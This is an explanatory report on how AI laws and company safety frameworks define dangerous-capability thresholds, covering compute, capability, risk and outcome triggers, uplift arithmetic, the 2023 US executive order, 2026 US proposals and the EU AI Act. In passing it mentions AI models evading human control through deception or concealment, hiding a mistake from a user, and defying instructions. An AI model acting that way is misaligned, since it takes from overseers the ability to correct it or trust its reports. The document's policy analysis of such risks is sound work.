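# How AI laws and safety policies define dangerous capability, and how the definitions are read

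## What a capability threshold is and what its definition must settle

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which an AI model triggers duties for the company that built it. The company may have to add safeguards, report to an authority or stop. The thresholds concern abilities that could help cause great harm, such as guiding a person with little training through making a biological weapon, or breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help.

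Capability thresholds appear in laws, international commitments and safety frameworks. Safety frameworks are published policies in which AI developers state their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). More than a dozen firms had frameworks by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

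### How a threshold works

The members' thresholds for biology are variations on one idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that a model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use. The developer of a new model then needs a test for that ability. It might give the model exam questions about laboratory work, ask biologists to try to get dangerous help from it, or run an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without.

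Somebody, usually inside the company, then reads the results and judges whether the description fits the model. If it does, the company takes on new duties. For instance, it might have to add filters that block requests about weapons before releasing the model, and guard the model's files more closely against theft. Otherwise, the company carries on as before.

The decision is hard because nobody can run the direct test. No laboratory will let an untrained volunteer try to make and release a pathogen, so all the evidence comes from testing parts of the task or harmless substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum says that one evaluation will rarely be enough and recommends judging on accumulated evidence, but it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient.

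The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that without a threshold set in advance, decisions about safety become ad hoc. An "if-then" rule also lets a company put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them, and makes it harder to put them off again once it does.

### Four kinds of trigger

Describing an ability is only one way to set a threshold. The table shows four possible triggers for the same worry, that a novice (a person with little relevant training) will use a model to make a biological weapon. The wordings and figures are invented, except for the compute figure, which matches one in European law.

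| Kind of trigger | How the line might read |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model. |
| Capability threshold | The model can find and correct a novice's mistakes at every stage of producing a known pathogen. |
| Risk threshold | The model adds more than ten expected deaths a year from biological attacks. |
| Outcome-based threshold | With the model, a small group of novices could carry out a specified attack that they could not carry out otherwise. |

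Training compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can estimate it before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known thresholds: 10^25 operations (FLOP) in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. But compute is a proxy for danger, and it is becoming less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several reasons. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute each year. A model can also gain ability by using more compute when it answers a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). And fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can change what a model does, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

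A threshold can miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a model trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A low compute threshold would give evaluators too many large, harmless models to examine. Even writers sympathetic to compute thresholds therefore tend to treat them as a first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute only as a "useful pre-screen".

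Safety frameworks use capability thresholds more than any other type. The Frontier Model Forum defends them as a compromise because capability is closer to the actual danger than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. The Forum represents companies that had already chosen this type, so its endorsement alone is weak evidence, but the comparison, though limited, seems right.

Specialists in risk management object that an ability is not the same as a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect context, such as who is trying to attack whom. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, and so cannot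 show that they are sufficient.

Risk thresholds address that complaint, and older industries rely on them. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Aviation can use risk thresholds because engineers have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for attacks that use advanced AI.

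Murray and colleagues tried to produce the missing numbers for cyberattacks. They built nine models of attack scenarios, each combining the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They then estimated how AI changes each factor, using a panel of nine security experts for one scenario and language models simulating experts for the rest. They estimated that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with a baseline of little or no AI. The human experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. Raman and colleagues expect the same problem with rare catastrophes generally. Without guidance from regulators, they write, an estimate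 may yield a very broad range instead of the specific value a threshold needs.

An outcome-based threshold describes a catastrophe and how somebody might use a model to cause it. A model meets the threshold if it makes that scenario possible. Meta's framework is the main example. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reproduces one of Meta's cyber thresholds, which is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice. Such thresholds are clearly linked to real harm, and a scenario can stay useful as the technology changes. However, it is difficult to write scenarios that are both realistic and complete, and an attack route that nobody thought of will not trigger a threshold.

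In practice the types blend. The shared biological threshold describes what a person could do with the model's help, which is partly an ability and partly an outcome, and the Frontier Model Forum classifies it as "capability or outcome-based". For cyber risks, the Forum suggests using compute as a first signal, then comparing the new model with a reference model to see whether the new one is materially more capable in the relevant field.

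### Working back from risk to capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a more ambitious way to combine risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company should first decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it decides about an actual model. They argue that a risk threshold is more principled, because it directly specifies how much harm people are willing to accept, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base a release decision on. Evaluators can test capabilities more reliably, but a list of capabilities provides no reason for drawing the line at one level rather than another.

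What connects the two is a risk model, an account of the steps from an ability to a harm with an estimate at each step. A simple version, with invented figures, looks like this:

extra expected deaths per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per successful attack

Suppose the limit is ten extra expected deaths a year, novices make five attempts a year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Then the largest tolerable increase in an attempt's chance of success is 10 ÷ (5 × 1,000) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The company next asks specialists what abilities a model would need to help a novice that much. Their answer, perhaps the ability to diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph and a vague description, becomes the capability threshold.

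The calculation depends on how many attempts novices make each year, which nobody knows. If they make fifty instead of five, the tolerable increase shrinks to 0.02 percentage points. A company could not check the result by experiment either, because if novices succeed 0.1% of the time without the model, a trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 0.3%. The step from risk to ability therefore rests on expert judgement, and any error in that judgement carries over into the capability threshold. The method does make the estimates visible, so an expert who thinks five attempts is absurd can object to that number, which is harder to do when a threshold is defined only by an adjective.

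Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also argue that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cybercrime, the limit should usually apply to marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds. This added risk should be expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also want the baseline specified, because a company that includes its competitors' expected models in the baseline can excuse its own recklessness by predicting that its competitors will be reckless.

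They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and expect decisions to rely more directly on risk thresholds if estimates improve. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration already sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than leaving it to manufacturers.

### Crossing a threshold and being allowed to release

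Crossing a capability threshold usually does not mean that the company must withhold the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two tests that developers apply in sequence. The first is an "enabling capability threshold", an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company deployed the model without additional safeguards. Google calls this a "critical capability level", and Anthropic and OpenAI call it a capability threshold. If a model reaches it, the company applies the second test, an "acceptable development or deployment threshold", and judges whether, with safeguards working, it can release the model or train it further.

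So a model can cross the enabling threshold and go on sale the same week. Safeguards affect what the company may do next, not whether the model crossed. Not every policy separates these steps so clearly. Meta's risk levels, for example, depend on how the company plans to release the model, so the same model could be assigned a different level if Meta published its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download.

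### Uplift

Most of these definitions compare a person who has the model with the same person without it. The difference is the uplift. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline tools alone

The baseline is whatever the definition assumes the person already has, such as a search engine, a library or the software of a given year. The person with the model keeps those tools, so a model that only repeats what a search would find gives about zero uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

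Reports often give a ratio instead, which can mislead because the same ratio can mean a large or a small uplift. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 34% with the model, an uplift of 24 points, but if only 1% had, it would mean about 4.5%, an uplift of 3.5 points.

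The subtraction measures only what Murray and colleagues call "efficacy uplift". They also describe "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks that people can launch, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. A criminal who sends ten times as many fraudulent emails with the same success rate has gained nothing in efficacy but may do ten times the damage. For biological weapons, a single success could be a catastrophe, so the chance of success is the natural place to start, and most of the argument over thresholds concerns it.

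### Seven things a definition must settle

A threshold that two readers will apply in the same way has to answer seven questions. Few existing ones answer them all.

1. Which actor? In the frameworks of May 2025, Amazon's biological threshold concerned a person who is not an expert in the subject and Anthropic's lower one people with a basic scientific or technical background, while Microsoft's tiers included people with doctorates. The choice matters because people start from different places. CSIS uses the picture of a ladder: a state or a trained laboratory has already built most of the rungs, and the same model may supply the missing one for them while leaving a novice far from the top.

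2. Which harm, and how large? Writing a plan, producing an agent and killing people with it are separate achievements. Google's threshold of that period referred to a "mass casualty event" without giving a number. Governments sometimes do give one. The UK's National Risk Register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

3. Which baseline? Some developers compare the model with the tools of a fixed year and others with whatever is available now, possibly including rival AI models. A baseline that moves can hide a slow rise in total risk, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

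4. How much uplift? Here the usual answer is an adjective: "significant", "meaningful", "material". The Frontier Model Forum admits that this leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes comparison between companies difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for describing how a trial would measure uplift without giving the amount that would count as material.

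5. Do safeguards count? A company can test the bare model or the product with its filters on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how far apart the answers can be. It estimates the existing risk, then the risk from the model without safeguards, then how far the safeguards bring that down, and takes uplift as the gap between the last figure and the first. A model could be very dangerous at the second stage and show almost no uplift by the end.

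6. Who decides, and on what standard of proof? The developer may judge its own model, or a regulator or an outside evaluator may do it. Whoever decides also needs a rule for doubtful evidence. One rule treats the threshold as crossed only when tests show that it has been. The opposite is a rule-out standard, which treats the threshold as crossed whenever the evidence cannot show that it has not been. A safety margin, a deliberate allowance for error in the tests, lies somewhere between them, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit it.

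7. What duty follows? Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that use a threshold as a tripwire, beyond which they will not release a model or will stop developing it, and others that use it as a step on a ladder, where each level brings a specified set of protections. A low threshold with a light duty may constrain a company less than a high one with a ban.

Leaving even one of these open can reverse the result. For example, a policy might require safeguards once a model significantly helps novices "to make a dangerous virus", and define everything except what counts as making one. The study of written plans suggests that the model has crossed the threshold. But CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. If making a virus means doing the laboratory work, the trial gives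 no positive evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. The two experiments were separate, so they do not measure one model on two scales, but a company with both results could defend either conclusion under that policy.

Suppose the company then amends the policy to specify hands-on laboratory work. It must still decide what standard of proof to apply. A trial of 153 people that finds no significant effect could miss an increase large enough to matter. After such a trial, the company would release the model without extra safeguards if its policy requires them only when there is proof that the model has crossed the threshold, but it might have to add them if the policy requires it to rule out a crossing.

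## United States federal policy and the phrase "substantially lowering the barrier of entry"

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave US federal policy a definition of dangerous AI capability. The order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that can do serious harm as well as good. The definition lasted less than fifteen months, and the main duty attached to it was to report to the government. Wording similar to its best-known phrase, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry", still appears in the EU's AI Act. Many company thresholds for biological weapons also compare what people can do with and without a model, and use an adverb similar to "substantially".

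### The definition, clause by clause

The official text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The definition first requires that a model be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels). The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and be applicable in a wide range of contexts.

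Then comes ability. The model must show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order gives three examples:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
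- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many possible targets
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment

The words "such as by" introduce the list as examples, so a model could qualify through a dangerous ability that is not listed. A model that helped only trained virologists would not fit the weapons example, which concerns non-experts, but an official could still have found that it posed a serious risk.

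Only the weapons example requires a comparison with how high the barrier was before the model was available, and the order gives no baseline for this. The cyber example describes what the model can do, regardless of what hackers could already do without it. The example about human control doesn't specify any degree. Read alone, it might cover a model that once hid a mistake from its user, so any limit has to come from the order's general wording about high performance and serious risk.

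The weapons example joins its four stages with "or", so helping with one of them is enough. A model could qualify by making a weapon much easier for novices to design, even if they would still fail in the laboratory. The order does not define "non-experts". The term might mean only people with school biology, or it might include a chemist with a doctorate who has never grown a virus and who needs much less help. The order's instructions on test results refer instead to biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors", which would include a terrorist group with its own virologist, and they omit the word "substantially".

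Paul Scharre explains the clause about easy modification in terms of cost in his notes on the order for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). Training a foundation model can take thousands of advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars. A few hundred dollars of further training can often modify it, and can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The clause therefore makes a developer consider what other people could cheaply turn its model into. But the order sets no cost limit for "easily". Almost anyone can afford a few hundred dollars, whereas a $300,000 modification would be easy for a company or a state but too expensive for most of the novices in the weapons example.

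Under a separate sentence in the definition, a model qualifies even if its developer adds technical protections to stop users from exploiting its unsafe abilities. So a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens is still a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model could answer them well enough. This is one of the few points on which the definition is unambiguous. It also suits a reporting duty, because a thief who copies the model's files can remove the refusals.

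### The compute figures

The order did not require anyone to judge whether a particular model met this description before its developer had to report. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim compute thresholds that applied until the Secretary did so. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

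Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, so the two figures describe projects of roughly the same scale.

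A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on the tests. Until then, the company had to include any results it had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. No test score triggered further duties. A company whose model tripled a novice's chances of making a weapon could have met its obligations under this part of the order by reporting that result and any steps it had taken in response.

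Like any compute threshold, these figures could miss a dangerous model or cover a harmless one. The interim biological figure was a thousand times lower than the general one, and it covered some models that did not meet the definition's opening conditions, such as a specialised model of DNA or proteins with fewer than tens of billions of parameters and no use outside biology.

One provision of the order used compute as a direct stand-in for capability. It required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary defined those models, the provision covered any model that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size described above.

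The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, again using a threshold of 10^26 operations, but had not made it final when President Trump took office. He rescinded the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another White House order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded one. The definition lapsed with the order. In practice, reporting had depended on the compute thresholds, so no one had needed to decide what "substantially" meant to apply the reporting requirements.

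### What it means for a barrier to fall

The phrase has at least four readings, and a model can lower the barrier on one of them while leaving it alone on another.

On one reading, the barrier is the skill a person needs. A model would lower it if, for example, growing a certain pathogen used to take doctoral-level laboratory experience and a person with a bachelor's degree could now do it with the model's coaching. This reading fits the order's concern with non-experts, and it excludes a model that only lets a professor finish a year's work in a week. But skill has no natural unit. Nobody can say whether the gap between a doctorate and a bachelor's degree is larger than the gap between a bachelor's degree and school biology, so there is no scale for judging whether the barrier has been lowered "substantially".

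Reductions in time and money can be measured. A model might cut a project from two years to six months, or from $200,000 to $50,000. Such savings matter if a lack of time or money was what stopped people. They might let a lone attacker start a project he couldn't afford before, but would make little difference to a well-funded group. The police would also have less time to discover a shorter project.

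The barrier can also be measured by how many people it keeps out. Economists use "barriers to entry" in nearly this sense, for whatever keeps new firms out of a market. Suppose 5,000 people in the world could make a certain weapon without the model and 50,000 could with it, a tenfold rise. Hardly any of them would want to. If one in a million would, the expected number of people both able and willing rises from 0.005 to 0.05. If one in ten thousand would, it rises from 0.5 to 5. These results differ only because of the guess about how many people would want to make the weapon.

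Uplift trials usually measure the remaining quantity, the chance that a person who tries will succeed. It is the easiest of the four to test, which is a reason to be careful with it. A trial that supplies free materials cannot detect whether a model makes the work cheaper. A trial with a deadline can record a gain in speed as a gain in success. If more people finish within eight weeks when they have the model, some of those without it might still have finished in twelve.

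### A tripling or two points

Even on the last reading, the size of a change depends on how it is expressed. Suppose a novice who tries to make a weapon succeeds 1% of the time with ordinary tools and 3% of the time with the model as well. The chance of success has tripled, but it has risen by only two percentage points. If the barrier is the chance of failing, it has fallen from 99% to 97%, a cut of about one fiftieth. A company would cite the tripling if it wanted to call the change substantial, and one of the other figures if it did not.

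How much the change matters depends on how many people try. If *n* people each make one attempt with chance of success *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

expected successes = *n* × *p*

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table applies these formulas to the invented rise from 1% to 3%.

| Attempts a year | Expected successes, without → with the model | Extra successes | Chance of at least one success, without → with |
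|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 | 1% → 3% |
| 10 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.2 | 10% → 26% |
| 100 | 1 → 3 | 2 | 63% → 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 → 30 | 20 | over 99.9% in both cases |

The model triples the chance of success and the expected number of successes in every row. With one attempt a year, that adds one success every fifty years, and with a thousand attempts, it adds twenty every year. The chance of at least one successful attack, shown in the last column, rises most in the middle of the table. At a thousand attempts it barely changes, because an attack was nearly certain without the model, but the twenty extra attacks a year still matter.

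The relative and absolute measures also rank models differently. Compare three models, each with 100 people a year trying the task it helps with:

| Chance of success, without → with the model | Relative change | Absolute change | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% → 0.03% | 3 times | 0.02 points | 0.02 |
| 1% → 3% | 3 times | 2 points | 2 |
| 40% → 42% | 1.05 times | 2 points | 2 |

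A rule that defined "substantially" as a doubling would catch the first two models and miss the third, which adds a hundred times as many successes as the first. A rule that required an increase of one percentage point would catch the second and third. The absolute rule is better for limiting harm, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend absolute measures for that reason. The relative rule has the practical advantage that it doesn't require an estimate of a novice's true chance of making a biological weapon, which nobody knows. A trial on a harmless substitute can show that a model triples success at the substitute, and an evaluator might then assume that the tripling carries over to the real task. That assumption may be wrong, but an absolute rule depends on it too.

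The choice also affects how to treat the order's four stages. Suppose novices can design a weapon 10% of the time, and one in a thousand of those with a good design completes the remaining stages. The overall chance of success is 0.01%. If a model raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 0.09%. That is nine times higher, but only eight more successes per 10,000 attempts. The model has still lowered the barrier to design, which is enough under the order because it joins the four stages with "or".

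The number of attempts may also change. If a model persuades people that the task is feasible, thirty a year might try instead of ten. With the chance of success still at 1%, expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, the same as if the original ten had each become three times as likely to succeed. If both changes happen, expected successes rise ninefold, to 0.9. An uplift trial recruits its own participants and assigns them the task, so it would not detect any increase in attempts. Murray and colleagues' "volume uplift" partly covers this increase, and the order's word "entry" arguably does too.

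### How much lowering is too much

Courts have interpreted "substantially" in other laws. In Toyota v. Williams (2002), a disability case, the US Supreme Court took it to mean considerably or to a large degree. Congress thought that reading was too strict and passed a law in 2008 to loosen it. Neither the ruling nor the law set a number, so ordinary legal usage is unlikely to settle whether to measure an increase as a tripling or as a rise of two points.

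In their paper on intolerable risk, Raman and colleagues recommend that developers separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk by comparing the model with a suitable base case. They would leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and judge the likelihood of an outcome together with its severity. On that approach, what counts as "substantially" depends on the severity of the harm. A rise of two points might be tolerable for a weapon that could injure one person but intolerable for one that could start a pandemic. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds because better data may arrive too late to be useful.

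Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's method of working back from a limit on harm would replace "substantially" with a number. Under the invented assumptions in the previous section, the largest tolerable rise was 0.2 percentage points, so a rise from 1% to 3%, which is 2 percentage points, is ten times the limit.

NIST, by contrast, focused on the baseline for judging a model's risk. It published its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025, days before the order was revoked. The revised draft emphasises marginal risk, so developers should compare a model with existing tools and models. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each developer to decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable.

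That baseline moves with every release, which allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success with the first of five successive models, and the later ones raise it to 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. If each developer compares its model with the one already on sale, none adds more than half a percentage point, and each can say it did not substantially lower the barrier, even though the novice's chance has tripled. A baseline fixed at the tools of a given year would avoid this, but it would eventually hold developers responsible for help that anyone can get elsewhere.

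### The June 2026 order and the White House Accord

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), centers on the term "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies and, if it does, give the government access to it. TechTarget reported that this access can last up to 30 days and that "covered frontier model" had yet to be defined.

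The 2026 order therefore specifies who decides, which the 2023 order did not. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as treating advanced models as potential dual-use tools without requiring licensing or clearance before release. The rule that the decision-maker applies is not public. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the President to publish the voluntary framework and objected to a confidential process. There may be good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, since a published test could show attackers what to try. But outsiders cannot tell whether the director has applied a secret threshold consistently, or whether it has changed.

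On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title does not set a level of capability, although it suggests a very high one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the title is the President's preferred name for AI in general.

The Accord is two pages long and concerns how companies supervise themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of supervision. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator should check them independently, and a committee of the board should oversee all of this. The Accord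 creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

None of those four layers sets a level at which a biological or cyber capability becomes too dangerous. An auditor could confirm that a company tests for biological risk and acts on the results, but would have no common standard for judging the company's threshold, so two companies with very different thresholds could both pass.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so a shared definition could still come from that work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials from the administration's AI task force have since met the six companies. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board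 reviews. But standards for controls need not include capability thresholds. They could specify who runs the tests and who sees the results without defining which results are unacceptable.

### Draft bills and proposals

Congress has had several drafts to consider, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two that appeared around the time of the June order. One was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The other was OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which would turn recent state rules into national ones and then stop states from making their own. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and have it measure how far AI systems are improving themselves.

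Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico obtained a copy that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Its trigger is the most specific of these proposals. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These are close to the three examples in Biden's order. Politico also noted a similarity to California's AI laws.

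Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The draft's risk threshold gives a number for severity but describes probability only with the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose the invented novices make ten attempts a year, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, and each success kills 1,000 people. The model then adds 200 expected deaths a year, and any single successful attack would far exceed the limit of 50. But the chance of at least one success in a year is about 26%, and nobody can say who will try or when. An official could reasonably find the risk foreseeable but not imminent,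 because a dangerous capability usually creates a lasting rise in risk, while "imminent" better describes an attack already under way.

The 2023 wording would cover this model more easily, at least on the relative reading. Some of that difference is reasonable, because Biden's definition led to a report, while Anthropic's trigger would let the government take a product off the market. The word "only" is harder to defend, because it would make the trigger limit the government's power as well as grant it. The journalist Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He also considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan.

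Other critics objected to the number itself. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports the complaint that the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Any risk threshold implies that some level of harm is tolerable, and aviation regulators publish such figures without controversy. The stronger part of the complaint is about who chose the figure, since Anthropic sells the products the law would cover. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", but the company said after the backlash that it would revise the draft.

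*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set the thresholds. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set common hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would be modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and federal examiners working inside the companies would check that safeguards matched each model's risk. The proposal doesn't define the levels itself, so the agencies would have only six months to decide what "barrier of entry" means and how large a reduction counts as substantial.

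Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, published its own proposal on 8 December. Its president, Smith (2026), wrote in *AI safety can't wait* that AI systems had defied instructions during the year and that the technology was moving faster than society's ability to protect the public. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists five steps the company wants from federal lawmakers. The first is legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities.

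The executive summary of the accompanying framework, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), is more cautious about an outright ban, calling for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put some capabilities off-limits. It calls most firmly for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes that Congress give the government powers in advance, escalating from requests for information and further tests to restrictions on computing power.

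The summary comes closest to setting a capability threshold in its treatment of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Limits on these systems would tighten as "autonomy, capability, and risk increase", while research that people direct with AI's help could continue. The summary does not specify how much autonomy would trigger each limit. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told the government to define the "safe frontier" itself.

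## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and, unlike President Biden's order, is still law. It deals with dangerous capability in two layers. The first sets which AI models carry extra duties, based on how each compares with the most advanced models. The second covers how much risk such a model may pose, and here the Act imposes only general duties. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail, but it leaves each company to define its own risk tiers and judge whether its model is safe enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

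### Which models the Act covers

The extra duties apply to the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is "general-purpose". A model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that used ten times as much compute but can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because its abilities are too narrow.

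Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*, an online copy of the law, includes the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

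*Recital 111*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not mention weapons, novices or a baseline without AI. It is a way to select models for closer examination, and the question of whether they are dangerous comes later.

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so usually nobody needs to run such tests first. The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

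*Article 52* in the European Commission's edition gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations can foresee that its model will meet the condition, so the two weeks could start before training begins.

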